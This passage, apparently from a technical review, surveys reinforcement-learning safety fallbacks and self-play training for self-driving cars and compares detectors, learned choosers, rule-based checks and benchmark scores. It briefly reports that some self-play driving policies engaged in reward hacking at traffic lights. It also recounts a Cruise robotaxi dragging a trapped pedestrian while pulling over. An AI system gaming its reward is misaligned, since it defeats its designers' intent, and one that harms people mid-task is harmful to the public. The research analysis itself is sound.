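Waiting for three alarms in a row before acting prevents fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent, because an odd shadow that sets off the detector is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur once in a billion decisions, while the detector would still catch 97 per cent of hazards. The benefit of clustering is that the 1,000 false alarms may amount to only 50 separate episodes, or one every half hour.

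Filos and colleagues set AdaRIP's threshold to reach a chosen rate of missed detections, which leaves the false-alarm rate uncontrolled. Fifty crashes cannot establish the false-alarm rate, because it has to be measured over long stretches of uneventful driving. Novelty detectors have the added problem that most novel things are harmless. A detector should flag a carnival float in the next lane, but the car should carry on driving.

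The harm from false alarms depends on what the alarm makes the car do. Easing off the accelerator needlessly a thousand times is a nuisance, but a thousand needless emergency stops would cause crashes. RIP's worst-case planning therefore suits rare hazards better than AdaRIP's handovers, because RIP's response grows gradually as its models disagree more.

### Learned choosers

In another arrangement, policies or planners that imitate people propose options, and a second component trained by RL chooses among them. The options stay fairly humanlike, and choosing among them is a much smaller RL problem than learning to steer from scratch.

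*Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) introduces H-ReIL, which switches between driving policies and was built for situations where a small change in the scene reverses the right action. For example, a driver should turn across the path of an oncoming car if it is slow enough, but wait if it is slightly faster. A single network tends to change its output smoothly between the two cases and may half-turn, which is worse than either turning or waiting. H-ReIL therefore uses one policy trained to imitate timid driving and another trained to imitate aggressive driving. A third policy, trained with PPO, switches between them. Its reward is a small penalty for each step and a very large one for a collision.

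The tests of H-ReIL covered five scenarios, including a car that stops abruptly and an oncoming car hidden behind a truck. In 100 runs of each scenario in CARLA, H-ReIL collided about as rarely as the timid policy and finished sooner. In the merging scenario, 49 people rated its driving above that of the timid policy, the aggressive policy and a single policy trained on both styles.

About half of the training runs contained the hazard, and the test scenarios were the same ones used in training, so the experiment does not address the base-rate problem or novelty. It also used only two driving styles, and in one difficult scenario even timid driving could not always prevent a collision. Switching also carries risks. Cao and colleagues constructed a small example in which random switching does worse than keeping to either policy. A practical case would be a car that starts across a junction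 and then switches to waiting halfway.

CIMRL, from the delivery-robot and self-driving company Nuro, comes closer to a fallback in the engineer's sense. Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024), in *CIMRL*, used an imitation-trained network to propose several paths and trained two critics to judge them. One critic estimates future progress, *Q*<sub>task</sub>, and the other future risk, *Q*<sub>risk</sub>. With a risk limit ε, the rule is roughly:

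$$a=\begin{cases}\text{the path with the highest }Q_{\text{task}}\text{ among those with }Q_{\text{risk}}\le\varepsilon, & \text{if there are any}\\[4pt]\text{the path with the lowest }Q_{\text{risk}}, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For example, a car with a risk limit of 0.1 might be behind a stopped bus. Overtaking has a progress value of 10 and a risk of 0.3, creeping past has 4 and 0.05, and waiting has 1 and 0.02. The car creeps past because that option has the highest progress value within the risk limit. Then a cyclist falls into the road, and the risks rise to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Every option now exceeds the limit, so a recovery policy takes over and the car waits. The recovery policy is a run-time fallback trained by RL, but it takes over only if the risk critic detects the danger, which is least certain in scenes unlike those in the critic's training.

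In Waymax, the proposal network alone collided in 41.3 per cent of runs and CIMRL in 16.8 per cent. SAC, which used no proposals, collided in 18.0 per cent, so choosing among human-like paths added only a small gain. CIMRL also left the road more often than the proposal network, in 21.7 per cent of runs compared with 14.2 per cent. Booher and colleagues explain that small heading errors accumulate and rotate the network's proposed destinations off the road, which may leave no good path to choose.

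The developers also tested CIMRL on 30,000 of Nuro's difficult scenes, with traffic that did not react to the car. The results appear to be indexed, with plain cloning set at 100 for both collisions and cases of getting stuck. CIMRL reduced collisions to 82 and cases of getting stuck to 55. Adding hand-written backup plans to its options reduced cases of getting stuck to 17, but collisions rose to 88. More options give the car more ways out of trouble, but they also give the critics more to learn. Nuro later ran policies trained this way on public roads, though these figures all come from simulation.

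### RAD-2's generator and discriminator

*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system of this kind from the Chinese company Horizon Robotics and Huazhong University of Science and Technology. Its generator, a diffusion planner, starts with random noise and removes it in steps until the result resembles a path that a human might drive in that scene. Starting from 32 noise samples gives 32 candidate paths. A second network, the discriminator, scores each path from 0 to 1 in the context of the scene, and the car follows the highest-scoring path.

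The generator first learns by imitation from about 50,000 hours of driving. The discriminator then learns by RL. A reward is a single number, which is little information for correcting every point of a path but enough for adjusting a score. The system attempts each recorded clip several times in simulation, and the worst moment of each attempt determines its safety reward:

$$r=\min_t\left(T_t-T_{\max}\right)$$

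Here *T<sub>t</sub>* is the time to collision at step *t*, capped at *T*<sub>max</sub>. If the cap is three seconds, an attempt whose lowest time to collision is half a second gets a reward of −2.5, regardless of how smooth the rest was. Training then compares attempts in groups of four by subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of −2.5, −2.5, −0.5 and −0.5 become −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the discriminator learns to give higher scores to the paths chosen in the last two attempts. A separate reward encourages the car to keep pace with the human.

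The generator also trains on edited versions of these attempts. When the car comes too close to something, the system edits the path so that the car covers less distance along the same line. If the car is lagging and no collision is expected, the system edits the path to speed the car up.

The table shows what each part contributed. The collision rates come from 512 safety-oriented clips, and the last column comes from 512 other clips that test efficiency.

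| Training after the first imitation stage | Collision rate | At-fault collision rate | Clips covering the full reference distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.264 | 0.516 |
| Discriminator only | 0.337 | 0.166 | 0.728 |
| Generator only, speed edits | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.391 |
| Generator only, speed edits and more imitation | 0.403 | 0.197 | 0.527 |
| Both, with more imitation (RAD-2) | 0.234 | 0.092 | 0.736 |

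Choosing among the generator's options accounts for only part of the fall in RAD-2's collision rate from 0.533 to 0.234. Choosing alone reduced the rate to 0.337. Teaching the generator to slow down reduced collisions further, but the car then covered the full distance much less often. RAD-2 combined the benefits of both changes by improving the options and the choice together.

Gao and colleagues picked the test clips partly because their imitation-trained generator did badly in them. That generator is also the baseline, so the comparison is biased against the baseline. This bias cannot explain most of the gain, because the collision rate fell by a similar proportion, from 0.509 to 0.250, on a separate benchmark of 256 photorealistic clips. RAD-2 led the best rival on that benchmark, Senna-2, by only about five clips.

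RAD-2 still collided in about 120 of the 512 safety-oriented clips and was at fault in about 47. Some of these collisions may be artefacts of the simulator, which shifts a recorded overhead map of the scene to match the car's new position while the other road users follow the recording.

### Manoeuvres that no candidate contains

A planner that chooses from a fixed set of paths cannot take a path outside that set. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example, which was an entry to NVIDIA's AlpaSim challenge from the Korean university KAIST. The planner chooses among 8,192 paths, each four seconds long, which the developers obtained by clustering recorded driving. It scores every path for collisions, staying on the road, progress and similarity to human driving, then scores the best 256 again. It also penalises any path that leaves the road or overlaps with a detected object.

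Lim and colleagues say that the car cannot make a tight U-turn or a multi-point turn, because no path in the set contains one, and that the set has fewer suitable paths for rare situations. On a lane closed by hay bales, such a planner might well stop, since ordinary driving often includes stopping, but it could not turn round in a narrow road and leave. Further training with PPO changed how the planner ranked the 8,192 paths but could not add new ones.

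Filos and colleagues had found the same limit with a smaller set of paths. Restricting RIP to 64 typical paths made planning 20 times faster and did not hurt performance in familiar scenes, but the set was useless in novel ones.

RAD-2's generator draws new paths for each scene instead of choosing from a fixed list, but it still learned to draw them from human driving. RL edits only the speed along a path. If the humans never swerved hard around an obstacle, neither the edits nor the discriminator would introduce the swerve. Drawing more candidates does not solve this. Increasing the number from 32 to 128 left the collision rate at 0.234, although the car completed the full distance more often.

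The system may also learn least from the hazards for which its options are worst. Gao and colleagues discard training clips in which all the attempts earn nearly the same reward, because the discriminator learns little from them. If every candidate leads to the same crash, the attempts all earn the same safety reward, and the clip may well be discarded.

### Independent checks that can reject a plan

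A check has an easier job than a planner, since it only has to recognise a bad plan. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, put a rule-based layer behind a planner that had learned by imitation from 300 hours of driving. The layer asks of each plan:

- whether the car can physically follow it, within limits on acceleration, jerk and steering
- whether it is legal, with regard to stop signs, red lights, right of way and the edge of the road
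- whether it overlaps with the predicted positions of other road users or comes too close to them

If a plan fails any test, the layer generates simple alternatives that follow the lane, such as keeping speed, keeping distance or making an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same tests and uses the remaining one closest to the original plan. A rule-based layer can also be much simpler, like the speed limit in the policy Lao Siji.

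In simulation, SafetyNet changed the number of events per 1,000 miles as follows.

| Event | Planner alone | Planner with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much slower than the human, and behind | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Extra demonstrations reduced the planner's collisions only slowly, so the layer provided a benefit that more data did not. Vitelli and colleagues also let the combined system drive a real car through downtown San Francisco. In simulation, however, the system still had 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, or one every 217 miles, and the car became more hesitant. Some of the hesitation may come from the planner. The developers attribute the planner's slowness to causal confusion, and a planner with the inertia problem may stay slow once the layer has slowed it down. The planner had also trained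 without the layer, an arrangement Geiger and Straehle warned about.

The SafetyNet test used the same two cities as the training data, so *AutoAgent0* provides better evidence about novel scenes. Its rule-based checker and recovery planner raised a camera policy's success on Fail2Drive by 20 points. A rule based on physics can apply to objects that no designer thought of. With 40 metres of clear road ahead, a response time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car can stop in time from a speed of up to about 21 m/s, whether the clear road ends at a lorry or a pile of hay. A rule that relies on a list of known obstacles does not cover unlisted ones. For example, the Fail2Drive expert hit the vending machine in every run.

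Both kinds of rule depend on the car detecting objects. SafetyNet's planner and its layer use the same perception system, so both miss any object that system fails to detect. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 decisions and the layer misses one dangerous plan in 100. If their errors are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in 100,000 decisions. But if half of the planner's dangerous plans come from undetected objects, the layer cannot catch those, and one gets through about every 2,000 decisions. The layer then halves the number of dangerous plans that get through instead of cutting it by a factor of 100. The check in AXE has the same weakness. Lim and colleagues note that it relies on the model's own view of the road ahead, so it can pass a path that leads into an undetected object.

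### Waymo's validation layer

The best-known check on public roads is Waymo's. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths Waymo's main driving model generates. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer is itself AI-based. The layer uses techniques that include RL to check every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law, and it acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

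Waymo's driverless service has a run-time fallback layer that involves RL. Waymo does not explain what RL does in the layer, so this is not proof that RL works as a safety fallback. RL might train the part that judges a path or the part that picks a replacement, and the evidence would support a different conclusion in each case.

The figures given with these descriptions are for the whole system. By August 2026 the fleet had driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver. In December 2025 Waymo reported that its rate of serious-injury crashes was less than a tenth of the human rate. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) announced a paper with the twelve acceptance criteria that the complete driving system must meet before Waymo puts a major change on the road. Together these are strong evidence that the cars are safe on the roads where they operate.

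They do not show how much of that safety comes from the layer. Waymo's descriptions of the layer give no figures for how many plans it rejects, how many of those plans were harmless, or how many dangerous plans it lets through. They also do not compare crash rates in simulation with the layer on and off, a comparison that Vitelli and colleagues made for SafetyNet.

The layer's independence is also hard to judge. In 2025 Waymo wrote that its foundation model, the large network behind the driving model, produces both paths for the car and "signals for trajectory validation". If the onboard layer relies on those signals, a gap in the foundation model's training could affect both the plan and the check. But Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so a solid object is less likely to go undetected by every sensor.

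### Braking, pulling over and evading

Even when a fallback correctly rejects a plan, it must choose another action. Braking is the usual choice because it needs no new path and reduces the energy of any crash, but it can also cause a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 15 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, she hits the front car with a speed difference of 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. If the front car slows at 2 m/s² instead, she can brake at 4 m/s² and stay more than 10 metres away. A detector that raises a false alarm every 100 seconds could perhaps be allowed to slow the car gently, but it should not be able to trigger emergency braking.

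Stopping can also be the wrong response to a real hazard. A car should not stop on a railway crossing, in the smoke of a fire or across a junction. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside physically clear lanes. A collision check would allow the car to drive past, and a simple fallback might stop it beside the fire. Waymo uses a vision-language model to recognise what is happening, so that the car can take another route or turn round. To respond this way, a fallback must be able to interpret the scene, and the car must have a U-turn among its available manoeuvres.

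Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but the car must first drive competently for several more seconds in the conditions that caused the alarm. Goel and colleagues illustrate their stopping rule with a car that has learned only on dry, sunny roads and "safely pulls over" in a blizzard, but that car never learned to steer across a snowy lane to a verge hidden under snow. Pulling over can also make an accident worse, as it did in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about six metres.

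At high speed, a car can steer around an obstacle in a shorter distance than it needs to stop. A car that can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² needs 1.4 seconds to move over two metres. The table compares the distance it covers in that time with the distance it needs to stop when braking at 6 m/s².

| Speed | Distance to move two metres sideways | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 14 m | 8 m |
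| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 28 m | 33 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 42 m | 75 m |

A car between 42 and 75 metres from an obstacle on a motorway can avoid it only by swerving, and only if the next lane is free. But the fallbacks described here are worst at swerving. SafetyNet's alternatives follow the lane, RAD-2's edits change only the speed, and the policies in Fail2Drive were much worse at steering around unfamiliar objects than at stopping for them.

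A fallback could have a better alternative ready if the car had learned one beforehand. Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues (2022), in *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, tried to produce one by paying a second policy to behave differently from the first. The second policy gets the normal reward plus a pseudo-reward, an extra term unrelated to the driving task:

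$$R_{\text{pseudo}}=-\frac{\alpha}{M+\delta}$$

*M* measures how differently the two policies behave, which in this experiment meant how fast they drove. With α = 1 and δ = 0.1, a perfect copy of the first policy loses 10 points, while a policy with *M* = 1 loses only 0.9. A crash loses 5 points and each time step loses 0.1. If the weight α is too small, the second policy still imitates the first, and if it is too large, the second policy neglects the task.

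The test was a left turn across oncoming traffic. The first policy learned to speed up and cross ahead of the first oncoming car. The second learned to slow down and pass through the gap behind it. Lecerf and colleagues enlarged that car's collision zone by half, to represent greater uncertainty in the sensor's estimate of the car's position. The first policy then crashed, while the second was unaffected.

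Lecerf and colleagues left the switch between the two policies to future work. It would need a detector, which would raise false alarms. They also chose a disturbance that the second policy could survive. If the sensor had instead lost track of the second oncoming car, the gap between the two cars would have been the dangerous place to be.

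## Policies trained mainly by reinforcement learning

A fallback can use only manoeuvres that the car has learned or its designers have written, and human recordings contain few hard swerves or U-turns. Some developers conclude that policies should learn to drive mainly through RL, with little or no use of human recordings. By 2026, policies trained this way had outscored both imitation-trained and hand-written planners on val14, nuPlan's best-known test.

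### How self-play produces near-crashes

In self-play, many copies of a policy share a simulated road, and the policy learns from the experience of all of them. A self-play simulation can put 150 cars on the same streets, whereas a driving log usually follows one car driven by a careful person. Early in training, the simulated cars all drive badly, so near-crashes happen constantly. The policy learns from both sides of each near-crash, as the car that cuts in and as the car that has to brake. As the policy improves, the traffic around it improves too, and the driving problems become harder.

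Copies of one policy can become too predictable to each other. If every car gives way whenever another pushes in, pushing in is safe in the simulator and dangerous on a real road. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe how Apple's system, GIGAFLOW, avoids this by giving each simulated driver its own priorities. In outline, driver *i* earns

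$$R_i=\sum_k c_{ik}\,r_k$$

The terms *r<sub>k</sub>* cover reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. The weights *c<sub>ik</sub>* are random. If running a red light gains 2 points of progress and carries a basic penalty of 10, a driver with a weight of 1 on red lights stops, while one with a weight of 0.1 drives through because its penalty is only 1. Each driver knows only its own weights, so it can't count on a car at a red light to stay there. Some simulated drivers are cautious, others tend to run lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

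The cars also start at random positions and angles on the road, so the policy trains on the off-centre states that recordings of human driving lack.

Even in self-play, most moments are routine, and GIGAFLOW's training discards up to 80 per cent of them. It selects them by their advantage, which is roughly the reward that followed an action minus the reward the critic predicted. A car cruising down an empty street earns about what the critic predicted, so its advantage is near 0 and training can skip that moment. If the critic predicted 2 points and a swerve earned 7, the advantage is 5 and training keeps the moment.

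### GIGAFLOW's practice and its results

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained the policy in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The simulated cars covered 1.6 billion km, roughly five times the distance Waymo's fleet had driven without a human driver by August 2026. The run cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million km. It used only eight maps, with 136 km of road in total, and the simulator stretched, sheared and mirrored the maps at random.

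Some skills took a large part of that distance to learn. In one diagnostic test, cars must merge when an obstruction closes all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million training steps, they left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but those in the far lanes could not reach the open lane. It took 100 billion steps, or 90 million km, for all of them to get through reliably.

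The policy also learned unscripted manoeuvres. It made multi-point turns to get away from blocked roads, and when the developers placed an obstruction 156 metres ahead, it took another route. The planner in AXE could not make multi-point turns.

The developers then tested GIGAFLOW on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training it on any of the benchmarks' data (zero-shot). It beat the best earlier results on all three. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios on nuPlan and 187 in 44,097 on Waymax. The developers examined every collision, attributed all 15 on nuPlan to faulty scenarios or other road users, and judged only five on Waymax to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

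Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' reading of the CARLA results is more debatable. A fifth of the infractions there involved pedestrians or cyclists who dart into the road and do not react to the car. They count these among the benchmark's limitations and say that preventing them would require drastic overfitting to such scenarios. The lack of reaction is unrealistic, but a safety fallback should be able to handle a child who runs out without looking. Training with GIGAFLOW's pedestrians may be poor preparation for this. As *SHRED* (2026) points out, all of GIGAFLOW's road users share the same vehicle-like dynamics, so a simulated pedestrian cannot turn on the spot as a person can.

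In a long simulation with every driver set to put safety first, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison favors the policy because all the simulated traffic was driven by copies of it with the same cautious setting.

An event that happens once in a million miles would occur about 1,000 times in 1.6 billion km (1 billion miles) of simulated driving, but only if the simulator can produce it. GIGAFLOW represents every static obstacle as a parked vehicle, so hay bales across a lane would probably be familiar to the policy if another system had detected them and measured their size. The simulator has no equivalent of a load sliding off a lorry, so further training in it would not expose the policy to one.

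Other groups have had mixed success in reproducing these results. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies on the map of a real city, but they performed worse than GIGAFLOW on CARLA and Waymax. The researchers traced the gap to specific failures, including reward hacking at traffic lights, in which the policy earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The policies also had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

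*Announcing OpenGigaflow* (Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues) describes an open-source version of GIGAFLOW from the car-parts maker Valeo, KE:SAI and New York University. It runs the original training recipe on one graphics processor instead of eight, and its policies, trained only on CARLA maps, match GIGAFLOW's benchmark performance. A university group can now repeat the experiment, or add a hazard to the simulator and see how the results change.

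### Rewards that multiply instead of adding

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues trained CaRL, published in 2025, on 500 million samples from nuPlan, about one two-thousandth of GIGAFLOW's total. Its reward is mainly the share of the route the car completes at each step. Minor infractions multiply that share by a factor below 1, and serious ones end the run. If the car completes 0.4 per cent of the route in a step while breaking a rule with a factor of 0.5, the step counts as 0.2 per cent. Earlier rewards often added up many terms, and Jaeger and colleagues found that PPO failed to optimise a popular reward of that kind when they increased the amount of data in each update.

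*DriveZero* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, uses a related formula to train a privileged planner called DriveRL:

$$r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\left(g_t+\frac{1}{H}\prod_{k=1}^{6}q_{t,k}\right)$$

Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is the penalty for a serious event such as a crash, *d<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if that event ends the run and 0 otherwise, and *g<sub>t</sub>* is a one-time bonus for reaching the goal. *H* is the length of a run, 110 steps. The six scores *q* lie between 0 and 1 and cover safety, rule compliance and comfort. If all six are 1, a step earns 1/110, or about 0.009 points. If two fall to 0.5 and the rest stay at 1, it earns a quarter of that. In V-Max, adding terms for speed and comfort made the car faster and less comfortable. Multiplying the scores makes that kind of trade harder, because one score near 0 brings the product near 0, whatever the other five are.

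DriveRL began each practice run from one of 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes, but it never trained to copy the human driver's path. Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. By default it did not use self-play. The other vehicles mostly followed recordings or the Intelligent Driver Model, and letting the policy control some of them brought little benefit on nuPlan. Xiaomi attributes this to nuPlan's reactive cars also following the Intelligent Driver Model. DriveRL therefore trained with much the same simulated drivers as it was tested with, an advantage that GIGAFLOW did not have.

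DriveRL scored 94.25 on val14 with reactive traffic, and an optional search raised this to 94.53. The search samples up to 64 actions from the policy, simulates each for five steps and replaces the policy's first choice only if another action looks clearly better. On a harder nuPlan test with reactive traffic, the search barely changed the score, from 89.18 to 89.15, although it ought to be more useful in harder scenarios. It added 1.16 points on the same test when traffic followed the recordings.

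### What nuPlan scores say about hazards

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 94.19 on val14 for a self-play policy from Applied Intuition, a vehicle software company, compared with 93.8 for GIGAFLOW. The 0.39-point difference is equivalent to about four of the 1,118 scenarios going from complete failure to a perfect score. Reported scores for a single policy can differ by more. CaRL has 90.60 in *TerraZero*'s table and 93.12 in Xiaomi's, perhaps because the tables refer to different versions or set-ups.

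Val14 draws on 14 common types of driving scene, so it mostly measures ordinary urban driving. InterPlan's harder scenes include construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers and overtaking with oncoming traffic. The table compares scores on both benchmarks, with reactive traffic and InterPlan's official set of 80 scenarios. SPDM is a rule-based planner that generates candidate paths and picks the best.

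| Planner | Main source of skill | val14 | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.13 | 42 |
| SPDM, 15 candidates | Hand-written rules | 92.28 | 42.00 |
| SPDM, 60 candidates | Hand-written rules | 91.60 | 63.66 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.73 | 25.8 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| TerraZero | RL | 94.19 | 70.87 |

Val14 is a poor guide to performance in the harder scenes. Giving SPDM more candidates lowered its val14 score by less than a point but raised its InterPlan score by more than 21 points. The high val14 scores of GIGAFLOW and DriveRL therefore do not show how well they would do at a construction site.

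TerraZero's large lead on InterPlan holds on the full set of 335 scenarios, where it scored 71.31 and the best imitation-trained policy scored 61.82. RL alone does not explain the lead, because another policy trained with PPO scored only 42.1 on the smaller set, about the same as PDM-Closed. Wu and colleagues credit the hazards in their simulator. They take only the maps from recorded data and add traffic cones, crashed cars, debris, parked lorries, crossing pedestrians and jaywalkers, in a mix that changes from run to run. The explanation is plausible, but the two PPO policies also differ in other ways. Retraining TerraZero without the cones and crashed cars would be a better test.

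Wu and colleagues acknowledge that InterPlan's hazards resemble scenes the policy had already practised, so most of InterPlan does not test TerraZero on hazards missing from its training. The comparison with planners that learned from ordinary nuPlan recordings is uneven for much the same reason as the one with the extended rule-based expert on Fail2Drive. It still shows that a policy can learn to handle a hazard without human demonstrations if developers can think of the hazard and simulate it.

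TerraZero still did worse on hazards it had practised than on ordinary driving. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 99.0 out of 100 on val14 to 95.5 on the full InterPlan set. Its progress score fell much further, from 92.9 to 67.1, so excessive caution seems to have been a bigger problem than recklessness.

The policy transferred to a new city with almost no loss of realism. A version trained only on American maps, with traffic on the right, scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. A version whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748. The policy apparently learned to follow the direction of the lanes on the map instead of always keeping right. It transferred much better than policies did between datasets in V-Max, though the measures differ. Where following the map's conventions is not enough, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human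 Demonstrations* (2026) proposes further self-play on the new city's map, which requires no recordings of driving there.

### Practice aimed at particular hazards

Putting a hazard into the simulator does not guarantee that RL will learn to handle it. SAGE-RL, a CARLA experiment from August 2026, exposed a policy to a rare hazard hidden from its view. Longer RL training with the hazard did not produce consistently safe behaviour, but expert guidance helped.

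Hidden hazards are difficult for RL because the policy must act before the hazard is visible. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 1,000 passes, and the policy loses 50 points for hitting her and 0.1 points of progress for slowing down in time. Slowing down avoids an average loss of 0.05 points per pass but gives up 0.1, so the best policy under this reward keeps its speed. Raising the crash penalty to 500 points would make slowing down the better choice, but to learn this, the policy would still have to happen to slow down beside a harmless-looking van on one of the rare passes when a pedestrian steps out. An expert who always slows down there can show the policy what to do straight away.

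That is an argument for keeping some demonstrations, chosen for the hazards that trial and error handles badly.

DRARL (2025) uses a fleet's disengagements, when human supervisors take over from self-driving cars, to choose training situations for a driving policy. Each disengagement provides only one example, and the supervisor may have had no particular reason to intervene. DRARL therefore uses a model that detects OOD states to look for a cause. If it finds none, it treats the takeover as casual and leaves the policy unchanged. Otherwise, it creates simulated situations with the same cause and trains the policy on them by RL. In tests on real robotaxi disengagements, the policy learned to handle the original cases and similar ones without becoming too cautious in general.

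This makes much better use of rare events than adding one more clip to millions of others. It shortens the time between the first encounter with a hazard and a policy that can handle it, provided the detector identifies what was unusual about the hazard. It can't help with the first encounter.

### From exact positions to cameras

GIGAFLOW, TerraZero and DriveRL are all privileged planners, so they never have to recognise a crocodile or a brick wall. A fair objection is that this removes half of the problem. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reply that GIGAFLOW trained with noisy and incomplete information, and that it coped with the hidden objects and missing traffic-light states in nuPlan and Waymax. But the policy still gets each object as input once the datasets' labelling software has found it, so these results are evidence more about imprecise or late detections than about objects that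 a camera system fails to recognise at all.

RL directly from realistic images is slow. Wu and colleagues report that CARLA renders tens of frames per second, while TerraZero simulates 1.3 million agent steps per second on one graphics processor. Xiaomi therefore used DriveRL as a teacher. For each recorded moment, DriveRL receives the exact scene and drives on for 20 steps. A student network, DriveZero, receives only the camera images from that moment and learns to propose the path DriveRL took. It proposes 64 paths, and training adjusts only the one closest to DriveRL's. A separate part of the network learns to predict the components of NAVSIM's score and uses these predictions to choose one of the paths.

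On NAVSIM, the student scored 94.8, the same as the human drivers, and 95.3 with extra simulated scenes. The result is less impressive than it looks, because the component that chooses among proposals trained on the test's own formula. It is also unclear how much the student gained from RL's driving skill. With a smaller version of the network, Xiaomi compared three sources of training paths:

| Training paths | NAVSIM score |
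|---|---|
| Human drivers | 93.92 |
| DriveRL | 93.61 |
| DriveRL, with added destinations | 94.41 |

DriveRL's paths were slightly worse training data than the human ones. The gain came from using DriveRL to generate paths to other destinations from the same starting point, which a recording of a human drive cannot provide.

The student also learns open-loop, by imitation, from moments in recorded human drives. It can therefore suffer from policy-induced shift even though its teacher does not. In HUGSIM's closed-loop tests, DriveZero averaged 39.4 out of 100. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes outside the usual range of driving raised the average to 46.6, but the score was still only 24.7 on the hard scenarios and 27.6 on the extreme ones, compared with 81.9 on the easy ones. Much of DriveRL's ability to avoid trouble is evidently lost in the move to cameras.

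DAgger offers a remedy, because a computer teacher can keep labelling indefinitely. In Gigapixel, the system from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the student drives in a simplified renderer and the RL teacher shows it what to do in the states it reaches. Gigapixel averaged 38.5 on HUGSIM, slightly below DriveZero without the extra scenes, but scored higher on the medium scenarios (51.9 against 47.2) and the hard ones (19.1 against 16.0). The two systems also use different networks, so this is only weak evidence that closed-loop practice helped the student.

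Yin et al. (2026), in *Pictura*, train a policy without a teacher. Their simulator draws each scene from the driver's viewpoint as a few boxes, lanes and lines, which takes little enough compute for large-scale self-play. The policy can learn from these drawings how perspective works and what other cars hide from view, but not what real objects such as hay look like.

RAD, by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), trains a camera policy by RL inside neural reconstructions of real streets. The policy first learns by imitation, and an imitation term stays in the objective during RL to keep its driving humanlike. In reconstructed scenes that it had not trained on, RAD collided about a third as often as policies trained by imitation alone. Its reward penalises collisions with moving and static obstacles, as well as straying too far from the human driver's path or heading. The penalty for straying helps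 correct drift, but in an emergency it could discourage a swerve that would prevent a crash, if the recorded driver had no reason to swerve. RAD-2 later moved the RL into a component that chooses among paths.

There are still few tests on real roads. Xiaomi has run DriveRL on a small fleet, with the car's own detection and mapping systems supplying the positions. It trained this version with self-play and added real perception errors to the training data. In a demonstration, the car drove itself along a crowded city road. This shows that the approach can work outside a simulator, but it doesn't provide a crash rate.

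### Driving among people

Self-play had great success in zero-sum games such as chess and Go. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that driving is different, because both drivers lose in a collision and both gain from cooperating. Cooperation depends on shared conventions, and copies of a policy can settle on conventions of their own. For example, simulated cars that meet in a narrow street might learn that the shorter one always reverses. This works between copies of the policy, but a human driver wouldn't know the rule. *SPACeR* (2025) objects more generally that policies trained only for reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans.

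GIGAFLOW's developers reply that fairly humanlike driving emerges without human data. In a Waymo challenge that measures how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic, GIGAFLOW scored 0.62, about halfway between a policy that never moves (0.50) and the recorded humans (0.72).

SPACeR instead adds a reward for behaving as a model of human driving predicts. The next table shows Wu and colleagues' results for vehicles in a later edition of the challenge. The distance is between the human's path and the closest of the policy's simulated attempts. CAT-K is a model trained on human recordings.

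| Policy | Use of human driving | Realism | Distance from human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO self-play | None in the reward | 0.710 | 12.73 | 0.038 |
| SPACeR | Reference model | 0.741 | 4.10 | 0.036 |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 6.07 | 0.006 |
| CAT-K | Direct imitation | 0.766 | 1.47 | 0.060 |

TerraZero matched SPACeR's realism without human data and collided a tenth as often as CAT-K, but its paths were about four times as far from the human ones. Some of that distance may come from choosing different routes rather than from driving in an odd style. Human data made a clearer difference with pedestrians and cyclists, where SPACeR scored 0.729 and TerraZero scored 0.688. None of these figures measures how well real people cope with such a car, because the people in the recordings cannot respond to it.

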